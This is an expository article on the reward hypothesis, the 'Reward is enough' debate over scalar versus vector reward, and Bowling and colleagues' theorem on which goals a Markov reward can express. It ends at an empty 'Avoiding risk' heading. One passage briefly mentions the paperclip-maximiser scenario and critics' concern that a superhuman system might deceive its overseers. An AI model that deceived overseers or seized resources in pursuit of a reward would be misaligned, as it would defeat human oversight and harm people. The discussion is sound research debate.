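# Michael Bowling's theorem on the reward hypothesis and the dispute over whether scalar reward is enough

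## What did "Reward is enough" and its critics claim?

In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton put forward the reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal amounts to maximizing a single numerical reward. The hypothesis comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error. In 2021 Sutton and three colleagues at the AI company DeepMind argued that pursuing reward could also produce all the abilities of intelligence. Twelve researchers replied that a single number is not enough. In a paper posted in December 2022, Michael Bowling and three co-authors proved which goals such a number can express.

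In reinforcement learning, an agent interacts with an environment in steps. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image or the position on a board, and takes an action, which influences what it observes next. It also receives a reward, a number that measures progress towards the goal at that moment. The agent chooses its actions by a rule called a policy, and it learns by changing the policy to increase its total reward. This total can be a plain sum over a fixed number of steps, an average per step, or a sum R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … in which the discount γ, a factor between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Because chance usually affects what happens, the agent aims to maximize the expected total, which is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. A scalar reward is a single number at each step, while a vector reward has one number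 for each objective, such as speed and safety for a delivery robot.

Sutton claims that maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward is a good way to think of "all of what we mean by goals and purposes". Taha, in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, dates the statement to 2004 and describes a 2023 session in which Sutton and the philosopher Julia Haas applied it to moral judgement. In AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), an interview with the psychologist Stephen José Hanson, Sutton responded to the objection that people want many things at once. He treated money, a big car, a house and good relationships as four routes to one goal, and said that people have to choose among them because, for example, buying a fancy car leaves less money for a nice home. Sutton did not rule out that reward might need several dimensions, but called the single number a "null hypothesis" to hold on to for as long as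 possible.

### The argument of "Reward is enough"

Researchers had often studied intelligence one ability at a time, with a separate objective for each, such as recognising objects for perception, parsing sentences for language, or reaching an equilibrium in a game for social intelligence. In *Reward is enough* (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2021), Silver, Singh and colleagues proposed a single objective for all of these abilities. Their reward-is-enough hypothesis is that "intelligence, and its associated abilities, can be understood as subserving the maximisation of ..." by an agent acting in its environment.

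Their first example is a squirrel whose brain acts to keep hunger low. To do that in a real wood, the squirrel has to tell good nuts from bad, move well enough to collect them, plan where to hide them, remember the hiding places and bluff about them so that nobody steals the nuts. It needs no separate reward for any of these abilities. A kitchen robot whose only reward is cleanliness, as an occasional human inspector might judge it, would likewise have to handle utensils, foresee mess from what people say and encourage small children to make less of it. Silver and colleagues think this view explains why an ability exists (an animal tells crocodiles from logs because a crocodile could eat it), whereas a separate objective for each ability describes only what the ability does. They think it also explains how the abilities fit together, since all of them serve one goal from the start.

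Silver and colleagues' main evidence is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games. Earlier researchers had split Go into openings, shape, tactics and endgames, and struggled to combine them. AlphaZero received a reward of 0 until the last move, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. From that reward alone, it discovered new opening sequences and learned to balance influence against territory and to play safe when ahead. The same method applied to chess produced skill in piece mobility and king safety. This is good evidence that a simple reward can produce varied skills. But everyone agrees on the goal of Go, so AlphaZero's success is not evidence about goals that are hard to put into a number. Silver and colleagues also grant that such games are far narrower than the natural world.

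"Reward is enough" also conjectures that an artificial agent that learns well from trial and error in a rich enough environment would in practice develop general intelligence, the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many contexts. The paper gives no guarantee about how much experience this would take, and it acknowledges that one can construct environments in which learning fails. It also leaves open which learning method would work. Sutton told AIhub, "Reward is enough for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution."

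The choice of reward hardly matters on this account. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that receives +1 each time it collects a round pebble. To collect very many pebbles, it might have to learn about tides, persuade people to help, drive vehicles, quarry stone, invent new machines or build a corporation. In their view, these demands come mostly from the environment, and a great many rewards would lead to the same demands. This is their answer to the objection that only a very carefully designed reward could produce general intelligence.

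TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (July 2021) called the claim in "Reward is enough" "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and complained that Silver and colleagues repeat it where they should offer specific evidence. The complaint has some merit, because one can make up a reward for almost any ability after the fact. Silver and colleagues accept that a designer can pick a reward to induce any given behaviour, but they say they are making a much stronger claim, that the abilities will appear under rewards that nobody picked for the purpose.

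A footnote in the article separates this claim from Sutton's older reward hypothesis, which holds that a reward can represent every goal. The reward-is-enough hypothesis holds that pursuing one such reward will lead an agent to develop perception, language and other abilities. Either hypothesis could be true without the other. An agent rewarded for collecting pebbles might become highly intelligent even if some human goals can't be expressed as a scalar reward. It is also possible that scalar rewards can express every goal but that no agent would ever learn much from pursuing one.

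Silver and colleagues state in one sentence, without a derivation, that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time, and utilities that seek or avoid risk. Later they class multi-objective and risk-sensitive learning among the special cases that researchers study for particular applications. They prefer to work on the general problem, arguing that its solution would also cover the special cases, whereas a solution to a special case seldom covers the general problem.

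### What the critics said about expression

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) first circulated their reply as a preprint, *Scalar reward is not enough*. They accept reward maximisation but object to the word "scalar". In the preprint, they called scalar reward "undesirable" for building artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the abstract of the version published in the journal *Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) made the more specific claim that scalar reward is insufficient for "human-aligned" AGI, meaning AGI that serves human aims. By then, three of the twelve co-authors had also made the case on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research website, in Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2022), *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*.

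Vamplew and colleagues agree that one can multiply each objective by a weight and add up the results, but they argue that this method cannot reach every sensible compromise. Suppose one option does very well on the first objective and badly on the second, another does the reverse, and a third is middling on both. If the third option lies below the straight line between the other two, no choice of weights will give it the highest score, although somebody might reasonably want it. They add that some preferences have no scalar form at all, such as lexicographic orderings, in which a second objective counts only when options tie on the first. Skalse and Abate, in *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, argued against Sutton's hypothesis on similar grounds, with proofs about multi-objective and risk-averse tasks.

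The two camps also disagree about which problem is the general one. Silver and colleagues say it is maximising a cumulative scalar reward. Vamplew and colleagues argue that a scalar is just a vector of length one, so methods for vector rewards also handle scalar rewards, but not the reverse. Scalar rewards are plainly a subset of vector rewards. Whether this matters depends on how many vector problems someone can reduce to a single number without losing anything, which is again the question of what a scalar reward can express.

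### What they said about abilities and design

The critics agree that a scalar reward suffices for knowledge and learning and for imitation, and that it can lead agents to develop and use a language. They do not agree that it suffices for the richer human uses of language, where a speaker may want to persuade someone today and still keep that person's trust for years. They also say that perception involves a trade-off between the effort of looking and the consequences of being wrong, and that nothing guarantees this trade-off is linear or stays fixed.

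The critics cite results from game theory in their argument about social intelligence. An ordinary game in which each player has a scalar payoff always has a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone, while a game with vector payoffs may have none. This makes vector games different and harder, but it doesn't show that an agent needs a vector reward to get along with others.

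The critics claim that vector rewards help most clearly with generalisation. An agent with a vector reward can learn about every component, including those that count for little at present, and can switch almost at once when the weights change. They argue that an agent that has only ever received one number has learned nothing about what to do if the priorities behind that number change. Silver and colleagues had described generalisation as coping with new states during one long life under a single reward, so the two sides are partly discussing different abilities.

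*On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared two kinds of agent in Hopper, a benchmark task in which a simulated body must move forward without falling. The standard reward is a fixed sum of forward speed, a control cost and a bonus for staying upright. One kind of agent trained on this sum, while the multi-objective kind learned many policies, each for a different trade-off. The experimenters scored both kinds by the same sum in six altered environments and concluded, in agreement with Vamplew and colleagues, that scalar reward is not enough for generalisation. For the multi-objective agents, though, they took the best score among the policies in each environment. Having many policies to choose from is the advantage the critics have in mind, but in use a person or system must still choose the right one.

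The critics also argue from animals. Evolution selects only for reproduction, yet the animals it produces pursue food, drink, company, sex and relief from pain, and Vamplew and colleagues find no single signal in the brain that could stand for all of these. They allow that one brain region may hold something like a common currency, but the relative values shift with context, since food is worth more to a hungry animal. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because hunger is part of the animal's state and a scalar reward may depend on the state. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025), which is itself critical of scalar reward, concedes that having many drives does not refute the reward hypothesis and that the harder cases are drives of a particular form, such as gathering food while keeping risk within a limit.

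The two sides also agree on what dopamine, the brain chemical people most often link with reward, signals. Vamplew and colleagues and Sutton all take it to signal the gap between expected and actual reward. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* cites newer findings that individual dopamine neurons carry errors about different features, which complicates the picture of one uniform learning signal. These findings concern how a brain learns, which is a separate question from whether a single number could rank its goals.

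In the rest of the reply, Vamplew and colleagues argue that separate objectives make AI systems easier to specify, correct and explain. Engineers setting goals for a self-driving car will list travel time, energy use and harm to people, animals and property. Vamplew and colleagues think it easier to state these separately than to devise one number that captures them all, and they note that mistakes in a reward often lead to surprising and unwanted behaviour. They propose a cycle of review in which the system learns a set of policies for different priorities, an overseer or the system itself selects one, and people examine the results and adjust the priorities or the objectives. A scalar agent can report little more than that its action had the highest expected reward, whereas a multi-objective agent can explain the trade-offs it made and hand a decision back to humans when it meets a trade-off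 it has never faced. In their example, a parrot is loose in an automated factory, and a system that has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production might shut down if it can't reach a responsible person.

The pebble-collecting example, which Silver and colleagues present cheerfully, reminds Vamplew and colleagues of the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment about a superintelligent machine that enslaves humanity and uses up all available resources to make paperclips. They find it worrying that "Reward is enough" calls for developing AGI without mentioning this risk. Their objection has force only if Silver and colleagues are right that pursuing a simple reward can produce broad abilities, since a pebble collector that never learned to build a corporation would not be dangerous. A vector reward is only a partial safeguard, because any objective the designers forget will be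 missing from the vector too. Vamplew and colleagues admit that their approach would not necessarily keep a superhuman system manageable, because such a system might deceive its overseers.

A defender of scalar reward can reply that a capable agent would work out its own internal objectives. Silver and colleagues allow for this: an agent's internal reward may differ from the designer's goal as long as it serves that goal, much as evolution gave animals drives that serve reproduction. Vamplew and colleagues largely accept the possibility. Taste, for instance, gives an animal immediate feedback about nutrients whose benefits come later, and there is evidence that splitting a main reward into several related ones can help a learning program. But an agent that started with one number would have to rebuild its internal structure to reason about several. They consider it more practical for designers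 to include that structure from the beginning, though they don't argue here that a scalar reward could never be enough.

### Who the authors are

Satinder Singh and Doina Precup, two of the four researchers who wrote "Reward is enough", also co-wrote *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021). It proves that Markov rewards, which depend only on the latest step, cannot express some tasks. The lecture slides *On Tasks and Rewards* (2022) give "Always go in the same direction" as an example. For instance, a robot that keeps passing through two rooms might be allowed to turn left in both or right in both, but not left in one and right in the other. If a Markov reward makes both permitted policies optimal, then left and right are equally good in each room, so the forbidden mixtures score just as well. A reward that also depended on the previous turn could distinguish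 the permitted policies from the mixtures.

Bowling has close ties to the same group of researchers. The University of Alberta's *Michael Bowling, PhD* lists him as a professor of computing science. Amii, the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute, lists him as a fellow best known for work on poker, including the first program to beat professionals at heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em. Sutton also belongs to both institutions. He shared the Turing Award with Andrew Barto for their work on reinforcement learning, as Edify's *the power of positive reinforcement* reports. Bowling and Sutton are also co-authors of the Alberta Plan, a research agenda for AI.

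In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) start from the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, which Silver and colleagues also quote. If that definition is right and every goal can be expressed as maximizing reward, then solving reinforcement learning is enough to build AI. Bowling and colleagues look for the conditions under which every goal can be expressed this way. They say explicitly that they are addressing Sutton's hypothesis, not Silver and colleagues' hypothesis about abilities.

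## What did Bowling and his co-authors prove?

Bowling and his colleagues proved that a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, can express a goal if and only if the goal meets five conditions. Four are the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, a standard definition of rational choice under uncertainty from the 1940s. The fifth is new and concerns how the values of two futures change when the same step comes before both. To prove this, they first had to turn Sutton's informal sentence about "goals and purposes" into mathematics.

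### Turning the hypothesis into mathematics

To make "goals and purposes" precise, Bowling and colleagues define a goal as a preference relation, which is a ranking of probability distributions over histories. A history is a finite sequence of transitions, and each transition is one step of experience, made up of an observation and the action taken. The ranking has to cover distributions because agents rarely control exactly what happens. For example, a courier might have to compare a route that always makes deliveries five minutes late with one that usually gets them there on time but occasionally causes an hour's delay.

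This ranking doesn't describe the environment, which determines which histories can happen and how likely they are. The agent has to work out how to bring about the ones that rank highly. One could instead define a goal as a desired behaviour, but then the agent would have nothing left to work out, and the hypothesis would be too easy to satisfy. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) that if the goal is just to follow one policy that picks a definite action in each state, a reward of +1 for each action that matches the policy and −1 for any other is enough.

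The next assumption defines when one policy is better than another. In a given environment, each policy produces a distribution over histories of length n. One policy is at least as good as another if, for every n beyond some point, its distribution ranks at least as high under the goal. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) notes that the preference may swing back and forth for a long time before it settles. For example, a savings plan can look worse than spending for ten years and better from then on. If the preference never settles, neither policy counts as at least as good as the other.

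For the "cumulative sum", each transition t has a reward r(t) and its own discount γ(t) between 0 and 1. After transitions t₁, t₂ and t₃ the total is

r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃).

If every discount is 1, this is a plain sum. The plain sum also covers goals about average reward, because a policy with a higher average per step eventually has a higher total. If every discount is the same number below 1, this is the usual discounted sum. A discount of 0 ends an episode, because later rewards no longer count. For example, if a robot's only goal is to deliver one cup of coffee, delivery can have a reward of 1 and a discount of 0, and every other transition a reward of 0 and a discount of 1. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, had already argued that a single fixed discount is too restrictive, using the example of a walker on three paths along a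 cliff. The walker's preferences look reasonable, but no fixed discount reproduces them in a model with one state for each path.

Finally, "well thought of" means that for any goal there are rewards and discounts that rank all policies exactly as the goal does. Under this demanding reading, a reward that identified the best policy but misordered two bad ones would fail.

### Four axioms already give a scalar reward

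The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms apply to any distributions A, B and C. Completeness means that, under the goal, A is better than B, worse than B, or equally good. For example, you may like an apple and a banana equally, but you must be able to compare them. Transitivity rules out cycles. If you prefer tea to coffee and coffee to juice, you must prefer tea to juice.

Under independence, mixing A and B with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better. Bowling and colleagues illustrate this with two coins that have the same chance of heads. One gives an apple on heads and chocolate on tails, and the other gives a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. If you prefer an apple to a banana, you should prefer the first coin, whatever the chance of heads. Under continuity, if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, some mixture of A and C is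 exactly as good as B. For example, if you like apples best and chocolate least, some gamble between them, say a 70% chance of an apple and a 30% chance of chocolate, must be exactly as good to you as a certain banana.

This break-even chance turns a ranking into numbers. If the apple has a utility of 1 and chocolate has 0, the banana has 0.7. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a preference relation satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u whose expected value ranks every distribution in the same order. The only changes to u that preserve this order are adding a constant and multiplying by a positive number, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.

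Here the outcomes are whole histories, so every history h has a utility u(h). Bowling and colleagues observe that this already gives a scalar reward. Let the reward for a transition t that follows history h be the change in utility that it brings:

r(t;h) = u(h·t) − u(h),

where h·t is the history h with t added at the end. When one adds up these rewards, all the intermediate utilities cancel and the total is the utility of the final history minus that of the empty one. Maximising the expected total is then the same as pursuing the goal.

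The drawback is that this reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. Suppose a robot has to fetch a pair of shoes, and one shoe alone is worth nothing. Bringing the right shoe earns 1 if the robot has already brought the left one, and 0 otherwise. With ten possible transitions, there are ten billion histories of ten steps. In general, a limited agent and a limited outside observer may both be unable to compute such a reward. Abel and colleagues gave a similar reason for studying only Markov rewards.

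This step is central to the dispute over scalar reward. If a goal breaks any of the first four axioms, no scalar reward of any kind has an expected sum that reproduces the goal's ranking. If it breaks only the fifth, such a reward exists, but it must depend on past events.

One objection is that people are not rational in this sense. Daniel Kahneman, Amos Tversky and other psychologists documented many ways human choices depart from the von Neumann–Morgenstern model. Bowling and colleagues reply that expressing a goal is different from the behaviour that results from pursuing it. A dieter who eats cake, for example, may still have a consistent goal of losing weight. That is a good answer where people fail to act on their goals, but it doesn't show that the goals themselves satisfy the axioms. The paper presumes that people can express their goals rationally.

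### The fifth axiom makes the reward Markov

Write t·A for the distribution A with the transition t placed in front of every history. The fifth axiom, Temporal γ-Indifference, says that putting t in front of two futures multiplies the difference in their value by γ(t):

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)].

A preference relation contains no numbers, however, only judgements about which option is better. To state the axiom without utilities, Bowling and colleagues move the negative terms across, giving u(t·A) + γ(t)u(B) = u(t·B) + γ(t)u(A), and divide by 1 + γ(t). Each side is now the expected utility of a mixture. The axiom requires indifference between these two mixtures:

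- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B;
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A.

If γ(t) = 1, both probabilities are one half. For example, a fair coin might decide whether you see a good film or a dull one, with a half-hour queue first if it lands heads. Under the axiom, you don't mind which film the queue comes before. If γ(t) = 0, t·A and t·B are equally good whatever A and B are. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) call such an event terminal, because later events no longer affect the outcome.

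The Markov Reward Theorem says that a preference relation satisfies all five axioms if and only if there are a utility function u, a reward r(t) and a discount γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that the empty history has utility 0 and

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

with the expected value of u ranking distributions as the goal does.

The proof is short. The first four axioms supply a utility function, and adding a constant makes the utility of the empty history 0. Define r(t) as u(t), the utility of the history that consists of t alone. Now apply the fifth axiom with A as any history h and B as the empty history. It gives

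u(t·h) + γ(t) × 0 = u(t) + γ(t)u(h),

which is the formula in the theorem. For the other direction, suppose the formula holds. Then u(t·h) − γ(t)u(h) equals r(t) for every history h, so it has the same value for any two histories. Setting the two expressions equal and rearranging gives back the fifth axiom, while the first four follow from von Neumann and Morgenstern's result.

Suppose there are two transitions, a and b, with r(a) = 2, r(b) = 1 and a constant discount of 0.5. The history aa has utility 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3, and ab has utility 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5. The gap between them is 0.5, half the gap between a and b. In the axiom's first mixture, aa has probability 1/1.5 = 2/3 and b has probability 1/3, so the utility is 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 1. In the second, ab has probability 2/3 and a has probability 1/3, so the utility is 2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3 × 2. Both come to about 2.33.

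One can also go from the utilities back to the discount. Repeating a transition gives u(tt) = u(t) + γ(t)u(t), so

γ(t) = u(tt)/u(t) − 1.

In the example, 3/2 − 1 = 0.5. Bowling and colleagues use this formula in an algorithm that constructs a reward from a goal known to satisfy the axioms. The algorithm ranks the empty history, every single transition and every transition repeated once. It then estimates the utility of each by searching for a mixture of the best and worst histories that is equally good. With 10 observations and 4 actions there are 40 transitions, so the algorithm ranks only 81 short histories, and the theorem determines the utilities of all longer ones.

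The formula fails when u(t) is 0, which isn't rare. In AlphaZero's games, every move before the last has a reward of 0. One can still find the discount from any history h with nonzero utility, because the theorem gives γ(t) = [u(t·h) − u(t)]/u(h).

Applying the theorem repeatedly to a long history produces the discounted sum that Bowling and colleagues assumed at the start. The same rewards and discounts therefore rank policies correctly in every environment with those observations and actions. Abel and colleagues, however, defined tasks by which policies are acceptable in a particular environment, and found that such a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

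The axioms also cover comparisons that never arise between policies. The fifth axiom compares histories of different lengths, but at any given step, two policies have produced histories of the same length. A goal that violates the axioms only when comparing histories of different lengths could still rank policies just as some Markov reward does. The theorem's conditions are therefore exact for preferences over distributions, but slightly stricter than necessary for ranking policies.

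The theorem as stated also requires that the discount not exceed 1, although the algebra of the proof works for larger factors. In backgammon, for example, a player can offer to double the stakes, which calls for a factor of 2 because the difference between winning and losing doubles from then on. Pitis allows factors above 1 as long as the future is discounted in the long run.

Pitis had derived a similar formula from seven axioms. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh derived it by adding one axiom, memorylessness, to the classical four. Under memorylessness, a shared past never changes the ranking of two futures. Bowling and colleagues extended the approach beyond Markov environments. They showed that memorylessness matches their fifth axiom with any positive γ(t), and that Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's stronger additivity axiom matches it with γ(t) = 1.

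### When a designer supplies the reward

So far, the agent could compute the reward from its own observations and actions. Bowling and colleagues call this the case of subjective goals. With objective goals, a designer has the preferences and sends rewards to a separate agent. Abel and colleagues describe such a pair as Alice, who has a task in mind, and Bob, who learns to do it. Alice may see much more than Bob. For instance, a cleaning robot's owner can see crumbs on a table that are outside the robot's camera view.

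The theorem still holds when the designer's observations replace the agent's transitions. If the designer's preferences satisfy the five axioms, there is a reward that depends only on what the designer has just observed. The designer could send the agent the reward and the discount separately, but Bowling and colleagues have the designer send a single number with the discounts already applied. In the example above, an agent that experienced transition a twice would receive 2 the first time and 1 the second, so the designer has to keep track of the discounts so far.

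A designer can also keep a record of the past and treat it as part of each observation. For the robot that fetches shoes, the record only has to show which shoes it has already brought. "Brought the right shoe" and "brought the right shoe when the left was already here" are then different observations, and each can have its own fixed reward. Bowling and colleagues expect that a variant of the fifth axiom, restricted to sequences that such a record can produce, would cover goals like this one. The reward still depends on the past, but through a record that the designer supplies. This works as long as a record of limited size is enough.

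### Two tasks that no Markov reward can express

Abel and colleagues had given two kinds of task that no Markov reward can express, and the theorem accounts for them differently. In the steady-state case, the robot starts in the first of two rooms. The only acceptable policy stays there forever and would turn left in the second room. Another policy also stays in the first room but would turn right in the second. Since the robot never enters the second room, both policies produce the same histories, so no reward can distinguish them, with or without memory.

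Bowling and colleagues trace this failure to their assumption that a policy's rank depends only on the distribution over histories it produces. *The syntax and semantics of goals* classes this assumption, along with the definition of goals as preferences over histories, as a "semantic axiom". The label fits because the assumption limits what can count as a goal. Somebody might reasonably care what a robot would do in a room it never enters, but the assumption rules out preferring one policy to another on that basis. If there is any chance that the robot will enter the room, policies that differ in what it does there produce different distributions over histories, and the concern becomes an ordinary preference.

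The entailment case, which reverses the task of always turning the same way, breaks the fifth axiom. The robot must turn left in one room and right in the other, in either order. If it turns left in the first room, turning right in the second is better than turning left. Because γ can't be negative, the fifth axiom then implies that "right in the second room" is the better future on its own. If the robot instead turns right in the first room, the same reasoning implies that "left in the second room" is the better future on its own. These conclusions contradict each other. Bowling and colleagues spell out only half of this argument. The other half follows from the good and bad two-step sequences that Abel and colleagues list in their proof.

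The goal satisfies the first four axioms, since one can give the two good sequences a utility of 1 and the two bad ones 0. A designer who records the first turn can therefore supply a suitable reward. No discount would make a Markov reward work, and Abel and colleagues note that changing how the rooms connect wouldn't help either.

Such tasks also arise outside specially constructed examples. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in small environments with four states and three actions, and used an algorithm to check whether any Markov reward made exactly those policies optimal. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no such reward, and sets were less likely to have one when their policies were less alike. The experiment used one fixed environment at a time and required all acceptable policies to be equally good. More sets had a suitable reward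 when the acceptable policies only had to score higher than all the others.

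## Can a scalar reward express several objectives or an attitude to risk?

A scalar reward can express many compromises between objectives and some attitudes to risk, but it can't express a limit on an average or a general dislike of variance. Bowling and colleagues test several disputed goals against their axioms, but they don't cite Vamplew and colleagues, so readers have to connect the two papers themselves. It matters most which axioms a goal breaks. Breaking any of the first four rules out every scalar reward, while breaking only the fifth rules out only Markov rewards.

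### Balancing several objectives

Bowling and colleagues imagine a self-driving taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. Suppose one policy scores 10 for punctuality and 0 for saving energy every day, another scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 and 4. (Neither paper uses these numbers.) Vamplew and colleagues are right that no weighting of the two objectives favours the third policy. If the weights are positive and add up to 1, at least one of them is 0.5 or more, so one of the first two policies scores at least 5, while the third always scores 4.

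A scalar reward can also combine the objectives in ways other than a weighted sum. Suppose the goal is to maximise the expected value of the smaller of the two totals, so that the taxi does reasonably well on both objectives every day. The compromise is then worth 4 and the other two policies are worth 0. This goal gives every history a utility, so it satisfies the first four axioms. The reward at each step is the change in the smaller total.

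A Markov reward may still fail. Suppose the goal is to maximize the smaller of two totals, one for punctuality and one for energy. Transition a earns one point for punctuality, and transition b earns one point for energy. On their own, a and b are equally good, because the smaller total is 0 either way. After an a, however, b is better than another a, because it raises the smaller total to 1. This breaks the fifth axiom, under which two equally good futures stay equally good when the same transition comes before both. A designer can fix this by recording the gap between the two totals.

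The answer changes if the goal is to maximise the smaller of the two expected totals. The compromise still ranks above the punctual policy, because its smaller total is 4 and the punctual policy's is 0. But the ranking reverses when each is mixed equally with the energy-saving policy. The mixture containing the compromise has expected totals of 2 and 7, while the one containing the punctual policy has 5 and 5. This violates independence, so no scalar reward can express the goal, even one that depends on the whole past.

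If only the expected totals matter, the taxi can do better than the compromise by tossing a coin each morning between the two extreme policies, which averages 5 on both objectives. Anyone who would still choose the compromise probably wants balance every day, which a scalar reward can express. They might also refuse the coin because random choices are hard to justify to customers, as Szepesvári (2020) points out in the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*. But without the coin, both goals rank these three policies the same way, so a scalar reward is again enough.

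Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, studied goals that depend only on expected totals. They proved that, with a fixed discount, a Markov reward can rank policies as such a goal does only if the goal amounts to a weighted sum of those totals. Apart from trivial cases, this rules out maximising the smallest expected total or counting how many totals reach their targets. They compare their result to a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. He proved that if a group's members and its collective ranking all satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and the group is indifferent whenever every member is, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't require a Markov reward, which explains why memory doesn't help with goals of this kind.

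Skalse and Abate also explain their result intuitively by saying that the right choice may depend on how much of each reward the agent has already collected. This intuition fits the goal of daily balance better than the goals they define. Szepesvári shows that a policy without memory can match the expected discounted totals of any other policy, as long as the policy without memory may choose at random.

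Objectives can also lose value over time at different rates. In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) describes a person who values both play and work. A day of play earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. The sum of the two discounted totals is 3.00 for working forever and 3.20 for playing one day and then working forever. The best plan is therefore to play today and start work tomorrow. But a person who reconsiders every morning faces the same choice each time and ends up playing forever, which is worth only 1.00.

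Pitis proved that this conflict is unavoidable in general when objectives may have different discounts and the combined reward must be Markov. In Bowling and colleagues' terms, only the fifth axiom fails. Play beats work by 0.5 to 0.3 on the first day, but after a day of play, work beats more play by 0.77 to 0.75. A scalar reward can still express the combined goal if it also depends on the day, and Pitis's general solution adds one parameter for each objective. Bowling and colleagues cite an earlier paper by Pitis, Bailey and Ba (2022) as proof that some multi-objective problems "cannot be collapsed to a scalar objective". That claim is too strong, because differing discounts rule out only scalar rewards that are Markov.

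### Keeping one total above a limit

Many practical goals involve doing as well as possible on one measure while keeping another above a certain level. For instance, a government may want to keep the economy productive while limiting the spread of a virus. Researchers call this kind of problem a constrained Markov decision process (constrained MDP). It has one reward to maximise and at least one other whose expected total must stay above a limit. Szepesvári concluded that the reward hypothesis "appears to be limiting" for such problems.

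Bowling and colleagues agree that no scalar reward fits, and trace this to the failure of two axioms, independence and continuity. The options below are simpler than those in their paper and show both failures.

| Option | Main total | Second total |
|---|---|---|
| W | 2 | 0 |
| X | 1 | 0 |
| Y | 3 | −1 |
| Z | 0 | 1 |

The goal is to maximise the expected main total while keeping the expected second total at 0 or above. X ranks above Y because Y breaks the limit. An equal mixture of X and Z has expected main and second totals of 0.5 and 0.5, while an equal mixture of Y and Z has 1.5 and 0. Both mixtures meet the limit, so the one containing Y ranks higher because its main total is higher. Mixing with Z has reversed the ranking, so independence fails.

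These preferences violate continuity. Since W is best and Y is worst, continuity requires some mixture of the two to be exactly as good as X. But any mixture that includes Y, however unlikely, has a negative second total and is worse than X, while W by itself is better than X.

In their example for continuity, Bowling and colleagues mistakenly treat a history called RR as breaking the limit, although their table gives RR a second total of +1. Replacing RR with the history LL, which has a second total of −1, fixes the argument. Their example for independence is correct.

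A natural response is to give up independence rather than the constraint. Bowling and colleagues anticipate this in an appendix, where they propose a weaker axiom, Sequential Consistency. It says that the best way to continue after a given history can't depend on histories that might have happened but didn't. Independence implies Sequential Consistency, which they find much harder to reject.

Constrained goals violate this axiom too. Suppose an agent will receive Z if a coin lands tails and must choose between X and Y if it lands heads. The best plan is to choose Y, which gives expected totals of 1.5 and 0. If the agent received nothing for tails instead of Z, planning to choose Y would give expected totals of 1.5 and −0.5, which breaks the limit, so the agent should choose X. The right choice after heads therefore depends on what the agent would have received after tails. If the agent applies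 the limit afresh once it sees heads, it will abandon its plan to choose Y.

Bowling and colleagues compare this to the familiar inconsistency of someone who prefers $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days but takes the $100 when day 100 arrives. Their argument is persuasive for an agent that will experience only one of the outcomes. It's less persuasive for a regulator who limits the average accident rate of a large fleet, because the outcomes that one car didn't experience happen to other cars. Pitis also doubts that rankings of histories should have to satisfy independence, because people often judge an outcome partly by what might have happened instead.

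In Szepesvári's example, too, the best behaviour in one place depends on how likely the agent was to start somewhere else. The agent starts on the left or on the right, and only its first step counts. On the left it can stay, which earns nothing, or move right, which earns +1 of the main reward and −1 of the second. Starting on the right earns +1 of both. The expected second reward must be at least 0. According to Szepesvári's formula, an agent that starts on the left 75% of the time should move with probability 1/3 when it is there, and one that starts there 60% of the time should move with probability 2/3.

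Adding the second reward to the main one does not enforce the limit, even with a suitable weight, which in this example is 1. Moving then earns 1 − 1 = 0, the same as staying, so every policy is optimal, including one that always moves and breaks the limit. Szepesvári calls the belief that a weighted sum can replace the limit the "scalarization fallacy". Methods for a single reward can still help with part of the problem, by improving the policy for the current weights while a faster process keeps adjusting those weights.

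*Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) studied a broader class of goals, including constrained ones, and showed that no fixed Markov reward can express this class. Singh co-wrote both this paper and "Reward is enough".

A designer who wants to keep the axioms can replace the limit with a penalty on each history that falls short. Suppose any history with a negative second total loses 10 points. Y is then worth −7 and X is worth 1, and X is still worth more after each is mixed with Z, at 0.5 against −3.5. A history-dependent reward can express this goal, but the goal is different from the original one because a good second total in one history no longer makes up for a bad one in another.

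### Avoiding risk

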